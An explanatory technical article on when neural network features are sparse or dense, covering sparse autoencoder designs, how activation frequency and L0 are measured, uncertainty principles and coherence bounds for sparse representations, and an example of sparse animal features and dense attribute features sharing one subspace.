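# Sparse and dense features in neural network activations

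## What does it mean for a feature to be sparse or dense?

A neural network's internal activations represent many variables at once, such as the language of a text or the position of a word in its sentence, which researchers call features. A feature is sparse if it is active on few inputs and dense if it is active on many. The difference matters in practice because the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a widely used tool for finding features in language models, is based on the assumption that features are sparse.

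A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to the same activation vector for each token, called the residual stream.

A single neuron, which is one entry of an activation vector, often stands for more than one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore looked for features along directions in activation space, which can involve all the neurons together. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Sparsity makes this workable because features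 seldom interfere with one another if they are rarely active at the same time.

A dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums rebuild the activation vectors. With $d_i$ for the directions, each of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ for the weight, or coefficient, of direction $i$ in the activation vector $x$, the decomposition is

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. If the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, this equation does not settle the coefficients, because infinitely many choices give the same sum. The further demand that only a few of them be non-zero can single one out. Finding that choice exactly is computationally intractable in general, as Bricken and colleagues point out, and they settled for a fast approximation. They had a second reason too: a stronger search might recover features from the activations that the network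 itself has no means of reading.

### The sparse autoencoder

The approximation is the SAE, a network with a single hidden layer whose units go by the name of latents. A latent is a product of training and may or may not match a feature of the language model. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number per latent, the pre-activation, and passes it through an activation function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

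$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \sigma(z)$$

The second half, the decoder, forms the weighted sum $\hat{x} = b + W_{\text{dec}} f$, where the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, while a separate mechanism keeps the number of non-zero coefficients low. The main types of SAE differ in which mechanism they use.

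Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the coefficients:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents. The penalty also makes every active coefficient too small. With a single latent whose right coefficient is $a$, for example, training minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that halving the coefficients and doubling the lengths of the directions halves the penalty without changing the output or the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues held the directions at length 1 to prevent this.

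Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK function keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations, sets the rest to zero, and leaves the squared error as the main training loss:

$$f = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The experimenter thus fixes the number of active latents in advance, at $k$ for every token.

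In a JumpReLU SAE, the type that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged and one below it becomes zero. The loss charges for the number of active latents, whatever their size:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

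Here $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero coefficients. Because this is a whole number, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually has no effect for a single token, which leaves no gradient for training to use. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss varies smoothly with the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the tokens whose pre-activations are close to $\theta_i$.

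### Two meanings of sparsity

"Sparse" can describe an activation vector or a feature. An activation vector is sparse if few latents are active on it, and the number of active latents is called its L0. A latent is sparse if it is active on few tokens, and the share of tokens on which it is active is called its activation frequency.

Imagine a table with a row for each token, a column for each latent and a mark wherever the latent is active. L0 counts the marks in a row, and the frequency is the share of a column that has marks. Counting all the marks by rows or by columns gives the same total, so after division by the number of tokens

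$$\sum_i \omega_i = \text{mean L0}$$

where $\omega_i$ is the activation frequency of latent $i$.

Suppose an SAE has a mean L0 of 70 and 16,384 latents, the size that Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives for an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. On average, each latent then fires on 70/16,384, or about 0.4%, of tokens. If ten of the latents fire on 30% of tokens each, they contribute 10 × 0.3 = 3 of the 70. They make up 0.06% of the dictionary and over 4% of its activity, yet the average frequency of the other latents is still about 0.4%. An SAE can therefore have a low mean L0 and still contain some very dense latents, which have little effect on averages over all latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues object to the common practice of scoring SAEs by the average interpretability of latents drawn uniformly at random, because a few very frequent latents that nobody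 can interpret barely lower the score.

Frequencies in actual SAEs are of this order. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and $k = 32$ has an average frequency of 32/4,096, or 0.78%, because TopK keeps 32 latents active on each input. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports mean frequencies of 0.44% for latents that recur when the SAE is retrained with another random seed and 0.18% for those that do not.

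Gao and colleagues trained one SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$. By the same identity, its average frequency must be 25%, so some latents must be dense whatever the language model represents, and they found many that fired extremely often. L0 is primarily a setting of the SAE, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that it has a right value. They put that value near 200 for the layers they examined in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. For the SAE in the example, raising L0 from 70 to 200 would raise the average frequency from 0.4% to 1.2%.

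### Choices behind the word "sparse"

A latent's frequency depends on the text used to measure it. A latent for drug dosages will be rare on web pages and common in clinical notes. The training text also affects which latents exist. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on medical text alone and found that capacity that would otherwise go to frequent, generic patterns went to medical ones.

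Statistics about activations and latents can depend on whether they include the first token position of a text, where language models often produce enormous values. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance of the activations lies along the direction with the most variance. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 97% with the first position included and 3% without it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was still 99.7% without the first position, because the huge values occur at other positions as well. Some latents of the Llama SAEs fire almost exclusively at the first position. Such a latent would have a frequency of 1/64, or 1.6%, in the 64-token texts that Gao and colleagues used, and 0.1% in texts of 1,024 tokens, the length that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used in *Jumping Ahead*. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude start-of-text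 markers from their statistics, so if the first position holds such a marker, the latent's activations there are not counted.

The zero point is a less visible choice. Suppose a feature has the value 5 on 95% of tokens and 0 on the remaining 5%. Measured from zero it is about as dense as a feature can be. But its contribution to the activation vector can also take the form

$$f\,d = 5d + (5 - f)(-d)$$

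The term $5d$ is the same for every token, so it can move into the constant $b$. This leaves a coefficient of $5 - f$ on the opposite direction, which is non-zero on 5% of tokens. The activations are unchanged. In an SAE, $b$ is learned during training, so the zero point is too. Shifting the zero point makes a feature sparse only if the feature has the same value on most tokens. A variable that ranges over many values, none of them common, is dense whatever the zero point.

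The set of directions matters as well, since an activation vector that needs one coefficient in one dictionary may need many in another.

Whether a feature is sparse or dense also depends on what counts as active. TopK and JumpReLU produce exact zeros, but other methods do not. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", in an autoencoder with nothing to push small values to zero. Of 128,000 sampled values, 99% were smaller than 0.00002. If any non-zero value counts as active, this latent could be active on nearly every token, but with any cut-off above 0.00002, it is active on at most 1% of them.

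A second cut-off, usually an activation frequency of 10%, separates dense latents from the rest. Moving it can change how SAEs compare. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs, an earlier design with a separate mechanism for switching latents on. The Gated SAEs had fewer latents above 10%, but about as many above 1%, and considerably more above 1% at higher L0.

### Coefficients and readouts

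There is a second way to ask how strongly a feature is present in an activation vector, which is to project the vector onto the feature's direction. The result is the readout. If the decomposition is exact, the readout along $d_j$ is

$$d_j \cdot (x - b) = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first term is the coefficient. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to $d_j$. For example, suppose $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and only the second feature is active, with coefficient 5. Then $x - b = (3, 4)$, so the first feature's readout is 3 even though its coefficient is 0.

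When dozens of features are active, some contributions are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, leaving small values spread around zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted such projections for SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and got a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. It was narrow at an L0 of 200 and much wider at 10 and 2,000. They attribute the extra width to latents that mix several features.

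The readout of an inactive feature is rarely exactly zero, so counting non-zero readouts would make every feature look dense. The same problem arises in an encoder, because its pre-activation is also a projection, along a direction learned in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a latent whose pre-activation is high when the feature is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through, so the latent looks denser than the feature. Lowering the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ would remove these values but would also understate the feature wherever it is present. The JumpReLU threshold removes them without changing the high values.

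The readout is still the better measure for some purposes. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. They correlated these distances with the readouts because the direction might encode position even on tokens where the pre-activation is below the threshold and the coefficient is zero.

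### How sparse are the activations of language models?

An early attempt at an answer came from Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They did not train SAEs. They fitted a dictionary and its coefficients by turns, choosing the coefficients for each activation vector one at a time, largest first, and then compared four measures of the result. Two had plain defects: the number of non-zero coefficients is sensitive to small perturbations, and the final value of the training loss depends on the scale of the activations. The other two divide by the size of the largest coefficient. The average coefficient norm, in its simplest form, is

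$$S_1 = \frac{\sum_i f_i}{\max_i f_i}$$

with numerator and denominator each averaged over the data. If all active coefficients are equal, it gives the number of active features. The normalised loss is similar but adds a charge for whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild.

Deng and colleagues tested the measures on artificial 256-dimensional activation vectors, each a sum of a known number of random directions. Counting non-zero coefficients overestimated that number. The two normalised measures were close to the true number up to about 20 directions and then levelled off. They also distinguished the sparse sums from three other kinds of data, including plain Gaussian noise.

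In all the language model families tested (BERT, TinyStories and GPT-Neo/GPT-2), the normalised loss of the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, was far below the value for Gaussian noise. Larger embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the dimension. Across the layers of four small BERT models, activations were sparsest at the beginning and towards the end.

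This is evidence that few features are active on a given token, but it is little evidence about whether some features are active on nearly all tokens. A feature that is always active adds only 1 to a count of active features, and it can lower a normalised measure. For example, twenty coefficients of size 1 give $S_1 = 20$. Adding one that is always present with size 10 lowers $S_1$ to 30/10 = 3, so the activations look sparser even though one more feature is active.

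The closest available count of dense features is the number of dense latents in SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that in SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 0.06% of latents (fewer than 79) fired on more than 10% of tokens, even in the SAEs with the highest L0. In an SAE with 16,384 latents on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues identified 21 dense latents that promote or suppress tokens with a particular initial letter. These were 20% of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of all latents in the SAE. This share is at least ten times larger than in the first study, but the number of dense latents is of the same order, so much of the gap may come from the difference in SAE width. The two counts also come from different models and layers, and Sun and colleagues found that the proportion of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to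 layer 23 and higher in the final two layers. If 105 latents each fire on more than a tenth of tokens, they account for over 10 active latents on an average token.

The most recent count of dense latents is zero. It comes from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch of data, so a JumpReLU loss can penalise it directly. *Gemma Scope 2* added a penalty on the most frequent latents, and with an aggressive version of it, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. Because the penalty produced this result, it isn't a finding about Gemma 3. If the residual stream contains a dense variable, the SAE has to spread it over several less frequent latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

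## Why can the same activation be sparse in one set of directions and dense in another?

An activation vector of length 1 along the first axis of a 64-dimensional space is as sparse as possible in the standard basis, whose directions are the 64 axes, because it has only one non-zero coefficient. The same vector is as dense as possible in a normalised Hadamard basis, which is another set of 64 orthogonal directions of length 1. Every entry of every direction in this basis is 1/8 or −1/8. In an orthonormal basis, the coefficient on a direction equals the readout, which for this vector is the first entry of the direction, so all 64 coefficients are 1/8 or −1/8.

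### The uncertainty principle

The example is an extreme case of a general limit. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, proved that no vector can be very sparse in two orthonormal bases at once if the bases are different enough. Call the directions of one basis $u_i$ and those of the other $v_j$. Their coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between a direction of one and a direction of the other:

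$$\mu = \max_{i,j} |u_i \cdot v_j|$$

Let $x$ be an activation vector, after subtraction of the constant $b$, that is not zero. If it has $A$ non-zero coefficients $a_i$ in the first basis and $C$ non-zero coefficients $c_j$ in the second, then

$$A\,C \geq \frac{1}{\mu^2}, \qquad A + C \geq \frac{2}{\mu}$$

Kutyniok (2011), in *Data Separation by Sparse Representations*, gives a short proof. Each $c_j$ is the projection of $x = \sum_i a_i u_i$ onto $v_j$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares, gives

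$$c_j^2 = \Big(\sum_i a_i\,(u_i \cdot v_j)\Big)^2 \leq \sum_i a_i^2 \,\sum_i (u_i \cdot v_j)^2 \leq \lVert x \rVert^2 A\, \mu^2$$

where the sums run over the $A$ active directions. Adding up the $C$ non-zero values of $c_j^2$ gives $\lVert x \rVert^2$ on the left, because the basis is orthonormal:

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \sum_j c_j^2 \leq \lVert x \rVert^2 A\,C\,\mu^2$$

Dividing by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ gives the bound on the product. The bound on the sum follows because the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so $A + C \geq 2\sqrt{AC} \geq 2/\mu$.

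In $n$ dimensions, the coherence $\mu$ of two orthonormal bases is at least $1/\sqrt{n}$. The squared projections of any $v_j$ in one basis onto the $n$ directions $u_i$ of the other add up to 1, so at least one is $1/n$ or more. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) notes that the standard and Hadamard bases reach this minimum. In 64 dimensions their coherence is 1/8, so a vector's counts of non-zero coefficients in the two bases have a product of at least 64 and a sum of at least 16. The vector along the first axis, with counts of 1 and 64, meets the product bound exactly. A vector with two non-zero coefficients in one basis needs at least 32 in the other, and a vector with four needs at least 16.

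A vector in 64 dimensions can also have eight non-zero coefficients in both the standard basis and the Hadamard basis. One example is the vector with a 1 in each of its first eight positions and 0 elsewhere, if the Hadamard basis is built in the usual way, by repeated doubling. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) gives the equivalent example for the Fourier basis, a row of equal spikes spaced $\sqrt{n}$ apart, whose Fourier transform is the same row of spikes. The uncertainty principle therefore allows a vector to be moderately sparse in both bases, but not extremely sparse in both.

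Few vectors are sparse in both bases, because this requires exact cancellation. For example, the sum of the first two axes has only 32 non-zero Hadamard coefficients, because the two axes' contributions cancel in the other 32. Changing the second axis's coefficient from 1 to 0.9 makes all 64 non-zero. *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions* shows that, for nearly all choices of active directions in the two bases, the total number of non-zero coefficients across both must grow like $1/\mu^2$, up to logarithmic factors, rather than $1/\mu$. When the coherence $\mu$ is as small as possible, this total grows like $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$. A typical vector that is sparse in one of these bases is therefore dense in the other.

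### Shared directions and near-zero coefficients

Coherence depends only on the most similar pair of directions. If two bases share a direction, $\mu$ is 1 and the product bound is 1, which every vector satisfies. For example, adding a 65th axis to the space and including it in both bases lowers the bound from 64 to 1, although vectors in the first 64 dimensions are as constrained as before.

The remedy is to leave out the shared axis. *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets* (Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei, 2011) shows that the product bound holds for any two sets of orthonormal directions, whether or not they span the space. The bound therefore still applies to the 64 directions that differ, and to whatever remains of a vector after subtracting its part along the shared axis. Two descriptions of the same activations may well share some features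 and differ in others, in which case the bound constrains only the part where they differ.

The principle also counts every nonzero coefficient, however small. In the example with coefficients 1 and 0.9, 32 of the 64 Hadamard coefficients have size 0.2375 and the rest have size 0.0125. The larger 32 account for 99.7% of the vector's squared length, so for most purposes only those 32 are active.

Riegler and Bölcskei (2018), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*, prove a version that tolerates small coefficients. Suppose that in the first basis $A$ directions hold all of $x$ except for a remainder whose length is at most a fraction $\varepsilon_A$ of the length of $x$, and that in the second basis $C$ directions do so with a fraction $\varepsilon_C$. As long as the two fractions add up to less than 1,

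$$A\,C \geq \frac{(1 - \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_C)^2}{\mu^2}$$

When both fractions are zero, this is the original bound. In the 64-dimensional example, ignoring 1% of the squared length in each basis ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) lowers the smallest possible product from 64 to 41, and ignoring 10% ($\varepsilon \approx 0.32$) lowers it to 9. SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, so the much weaker tolerant version is the relevant one for them.

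### Choosing the sparsest representation

An activation vector has only one set of coefficients in an orthonormal basis, but it can have many in the larger dictionary of a typical SAE. For example, the 64 axes and the 64 Hadamard directions together form a dictionary of 128 directions. In this dictionary, a vector along the first axis can be represented with one non-zero coefficient, with 64, or with any of infinitely many mixtures of those two representations.

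The joint dictionary can sparsely represent some vectors that are dense in both bases. The sum of one axis and one Hadamard direction, for example, has 64 non-zero coefficients in either basis but two in the joint dictionary. Both parts of this sum are sparse in their own basis, whereas *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding* (Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues, 2020) analyses sums in which one part is dense. A vector is sparse in the joint dictionary if its sparsest representation has few non-zero coefficients. If two representations tie for sparsest, there is no single answer to which features are active.

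The uncertainty principle gives a condition under which this cannot happen. If a vector has two different representations in the joint dictionary, subtracting one from the other and moving the Hadamard terms to the other side of the equation gives a non-zero vector written once with axes only and once with Hadamard directions only. The numbers of terms on the two sides must add up to at least $2/\mu$. The two representations together have at least as many non-zero coefficients as their difference, so their counts also add up to at least $2/\mu$. If one representation has fewer than $1/\mu$ non-zero coefficients, every other has more than $1/\mu$. In the example, $1/\mu$ is 8, so a vector can have at most one representation with seven or fewer non-zero coefficients. It can have two with eight, since the vector with a 1 in its first eight positions and 0 elsewhere is both a sum of eight axes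 and a sum of eight Hadamard directions.

For dictionaries in general, Bruckstein and colleagues use the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent directions. Subtracting one representation of a vector from another gives a combination of directions that adds up to zero, so together the two representations use at least as many directions as the spark. A representation with fewer than half that many non-zero coefficients is therefore sparser than any other.

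Finding the spark requires a search through subsets of directions, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. A cheaper route uses the dictionary's self-coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions of the same dictionary. Suppose $p$ directions add up to zero with certain coefficients, the largest of which has size $c$. The other $p - 1$ must cancel that term, and each contributes at most $\mu c$ along its direction, where $\mu$ is now the self-coherence. Hence $(p-1)\mu \geq 1$, and the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. A representation with $k$ non-zero coefficients is therefore the unique sparsest one if

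$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) extended the analysis behind the coherence bound from two bases to general dictionaries. When the number of nonzero coefficients is below this bound, the representation with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is also the sparsest, so routine optimisation can find it without an intractable search.

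The bound is conservative because it does not use any structure in the dictionary. For the 128 directions of the example, it guarantees uniqueness only up to four non-zero coefficients instead of seven. Kuppinger and colleagues recover the limit of seven by treating the dictionary as two parts. If each part has self-coherence $\beta$ and the coherence between them is $\mu$, with $\beta$ no larger than $\mu$, the condition becomes $k < (1 + \beta)/(\mu + \beta)$. For two orthonormal bases, $\beta = 0$ and the condition is $k < 1/\mu$. When $\beta = \mu$, it reduces to the coherence bound.

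### What the bound implies for SAEs

A dictionary of $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions has a self-coherence of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}}$$

The reason is a result by Welch, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states in a general form. The squared cosine similarities between all pairs, including each direction with itself, average at least $1/n$, so the largest one between different directions cannot be arbitrarily small. For an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, where $n = 2{,}304$, the self-coherence is at least 0.019 and the coherence bound covers at most 26 active latents. The mean L0 in the earlier example was 70, so the guarantee would not apply even to an ideal dictionary of this size.

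*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, because the usual activation functions do not allow negative coefficients. Opposite directions have an absolute cosine similarity of 1, and at that value the bound does not guarantee that a sparse representation is unique. This may be harmless, because the theorem counts $3d$ and $(-3)(-d)$ as different representations of one vector, but an SAE without negative coefficients can only produce the first.

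The coherence bound can also be far too pessimistic. For example, 2,304 directions drawn at random in 2,304 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so their spark is 2,305, which guarantees uniqueness up to 1,152 non-zero coefficients. But this guarantee applies only to exact sums. When some reconstruction error is acceptable, two different representations can both fit the activation even if their directions are only nearly dependent.

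Nelson and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, the restricted isometry property. With $D$ for the matrix of directions and $f$ for a sparse vector of coefficients, it requires

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert f \rVert^2 \leq \lVert D f \rVert^2 \leq (1 + \delta)\lVert f \rVert^2$$

for some small $\delta$, so that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out. Checking every possible group is infeasible, so they check only the groups that arise by pooling the active latents of two inputs from the data. Under this condition and some further assumptions, retraining gives nearly the same coefficients.

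They also prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that meets the same error tolerance but activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs with identical directions could therefore differ in which latents are active, and so in how dense each latent is. The theorem doesn't show that SAEs trained on language models have such dictionaries.

### Density within a subspace

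A feature can be sparse over a whole data set but dense on a subset of its tokens. Suppose that 50 features are all active on the same 2% of tokens and on no others, perhaps because they describe computer code and the model mostly reads prose. Each has an activation frequency of 2%, far below the usual 10% threshold for dense latents, and together they add 50 × 0.02 = 1 to the mean L0. That mean comes from adding 50 on each code token and 0 on every other token.

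If we count only the tokens whose activation vectors have a component in the subspace spanned by these 50 directions, every feature in the family is active on all of them, so each feature has a density of 100% within the subspace. In general, a feature's density within the subspace is its activation frequency divided by the share of tokens on which any feature in the family is active.

Three kinds of family, each with 50 features, show how far the measures can diverge:

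| Family | Frequency of each feature | Density within the subspace | Features active when the family is active | Contribution to mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Rarely on but jointly active | 2% | 100% | 50 | 1 |
| Mutually exclusive, one active on every token | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |

An always-on family might consist of variables that have a value for every token, such as its position in the text and in the sentence. A mutually exclusive family might record which of 50 equally common languages a text is in. The jointly active and mutually exclusive families have the same frequencies and add the same amount to the mean L0, so neither statistic can distinguish them, but co-activation can. Any two features are active together on 2% of tokens in the jointly active family and on none in the exclusive family. If 50 features with a frequency of 2% were independent,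 any two would be active together on 0.04% of tokens. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) records co-activation in SAEs as a matrix with one entry for each pair of latents, computed from the products of their coefficients.

Mutual exclusion also affects which directions a family can use. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents an SAE that selects its latents one at a time, each based on what the earlier ones left unexplained. Its dictionary can hold closely aligned directions as long as they are not active on the same input. These directions are still easy to confuse, because if two have a cosine similarity of 0.95, using one in place of the other leaves an error of only 10% of the squared length. The condition of Nelson and colleagues pools latents from different inputs, so a closely aligned pair makes the condition harder to satisfy even if the two are never active together.

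### Changing the directions within a subspace

Changing the directions used to describe activations can turn a sparse set of features into a dense one. Suppose 64 mutually exclusive features lie along orthogonal directions, and exactly one is active on each token. In a Hadamard basis of the same subspace, all 64 coefficients are non-zero on every token. Both sets describe the same activations, much as an animal can be identified by its name or by a list of its attributes.

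A dense description can be turned into a sparse one only for some data. It is possible here because the 64 Hadamard coefficients, up to a common scale, take only 64 of the $2^{64}$ possible sign patterns. If the coefficients varied independently, there might be no sparse description.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) contains a simple model of that situation. It represents activations related to reasoning as

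$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $g$ is a Gaussian random vector spread evenly over $k - 1$ further directions, all orthogonal to each other and to $v_1$. The first term is the same every time, and everything that distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another is in $g$. Because $g$ varies equally in all of its directions, its distribution looks the same in every orthonormal basis of its subspace, and its coefficients are practically never zero. No rotation of those directions makes it sparse.

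With $k = 50$, a code that keeps only the ten largest of the 49 coefficients of $g$ retains about two thirds of its squared length on average, and the ten it keeps differ from one vector to the next. If such activations occur on 2% of tokens, each of these directions would be active on about 0.4% of tokens, although the underlying variable has a value on all of that 2%. A low activation frequency can therefore come from the code rather than from the variable. The model is idealised, and whether real reasoning activations vary this evenly is an empirical question.

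Eldar and colleagues measure sparsity in a way that does not depend on the directions chosen within a subspace. They divide the dictionary into blocks and call a vector block-sparse if few blocks contain non-zero coefficients. If each family is a block, the jointly active family of 50 counts as one active block, and rotating its directions does not change that count. Their uncertainty principle for blocks has the same form as the original, with $\mu$ replaced by the largest cosine similarity between any vector in a block of one basis and any vector in a block of the other. If two bases contain blocks that span the same subspace, that value is 1 and the bound places no useful limit on sparsity. This is appropriate because the two bases then differ only in the directions they use within the block.

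Block-sparsity describes families of features well when the features are rarely active but occur together, but it requires knowing in advance which directions belong together. Standard SAEs don't have this information, and their sparsity mechanisms count each active latent separately. Block-sparsity also hides the structure of families whose features are mutually exclusive, because a family of 50 features counts as one active block whether one feature is active or all 50 are.

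## Can a network use a sparse family and a dense family in the same subspace?

Different parts of a network can use different sets of directions in the same subspace, even though an analyst writing an activation vector as a sum has to choose one set for each subspace. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who works on reverse-engineering language models, gives an example in which a network uses both a sparse family and a dense family in the same subspace.

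### The example of animals and attributes

Suppose a language model has 1,000 features for animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot. Each is rarely active and has its own direction $d_i$ of length 1, but all 1,000 directions lie in a subspace of only 50 dimensions. Fifty other directions $u_j$ span the same subspace, and each of these stands for an attribute, such as size, furriness or length of tail. If we take the attribute directions to be orthonormal, which keeps the arithmetic simple, then every animal is a particular setting of the fifty attributes:

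$$d_{\text{elephant}} = \sum_{j=1}^{50} a_j\,u_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{50} a_j^2 = 1$$

If the attributes contribute equally, each $a_j$ is $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ or its negative. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation vector in this subspace is $x = d_{\text{elephant}}$. This vector can be written with one coefficient of 1 in the animal family or with fifty coefficients of size about 0.14 in the attribute family.

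The two families also have very different frequencies. If animals come up on 2% of tokens and all 1,000 are equally common, each animal feature is active on 0.002% of tokens. The attribute features are all active on the same 2% of tokens, so they are a jointly active family like the earlier one. Some attributes may be active on other tokens too, because the network might also use its size direction for houses and economies.

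Both families are real for the network because it has circuits that use each of them. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one particular computation. Some circuits look up facts about a single animal, so they read along that animal's direction. Others work with an attribute. For example, a circuit might infer that a furry animal will cause problems for people with allergies, and it needs only the furriness direction to do this.

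A network can read both sparse and dense features from the same vector. For an elephant, the readout along $d_{\text{elephant}}$ is 1 and the readout along $u_{\text{size}}$ is 0.14. For an animal with a random direction, the elephant readout typically has a magnitude of about 0.14, and it exceeds 0.5 for only about one random direction in 10,000. A circuit with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore respond to elephants and ignore nearly all the other animals. Similar animals are harder to tell apart. A rhinoceros with the elephant's values on 40 attributes and the opposite values on the other ten would have an elephant readout of 0.6, so the circuit would respond to it too.

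### Why the two families do not add up

Each family rebuilds the activation vector by itself. With $c_i$ for the coefficients of the animals and $c'_j$ for those of the attributes,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\,d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j\,u_j$$

Adding the two sums gives $2x$, so the vector is not the sum of all the features that the network uses. A vector can have any number of correct readouts, but they can't always all serve as coefficients in one sum that equals the vector. For example, $(3, 4)$ has a readout of 3 along $(1, 0)$, 4 along $(0, 1)$ and 5 along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and three circuits could use these readouts side by side. But three times the first direction plus four times the second already gives the whole vector, and so does five times the third, so adding all three terms gives twice the vector.

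A dictionary can still contain all 1,050 directions, as long as the two families divide the vector between them:

$$x = t\sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\,d_i + (1-t)\sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j\,u_j$$

With $t = 1/2$, the elephant coefficient is 0.5 and the size coefficient is 0.07. The reconstruction is still $x$, but the circuits use 1 and 0.14. The animal coefficients match the values that the circuits use only if $t = 1$, and the attribute coefficients only if $t = 0$. A better encoder would not help, because if all 1,050 coefficients had the values that the circuits use, the sum would be $2x$.

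Bushnaq challenges a set of assumptions that researchers often make without noticing. They assume that each feature is a single number, that a projection of the activation vector approximately recovers this number, and that the vector is the sum of each feature times its direction. The example satisfies the first two assumptions but violates the third, so the third does not follow from the first two.

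*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses "feature family" in a different sense, for a cluster of latents in one SAE, with a dense parent for a broad topic and several sparser children for subtopics. Its method links latents that fire on the same inputs and points each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. When a parent and child are both active, their contributions are added together, so the child only has to add what the parent leaves out. The animals and the attributes are each a complete description of the same subspace, so a sum over either family can describe a vector there without the other.

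### What the circuit graph looks like

Researchers often draw a network's computation as a graph, in which the nodes are the directions of a dictionary and the edges show how much each one contributes to a later step. If a circuit reads along a direction $w$, the contribution of a node is its coefficient times the dot product of $w$ with the node's direction. The choice of dictionary then decides which circuits look simple:

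| Dictionary | Edges into the circuit that reads "elephant" | Edges into the circuit that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attributes | 50 | 1 |
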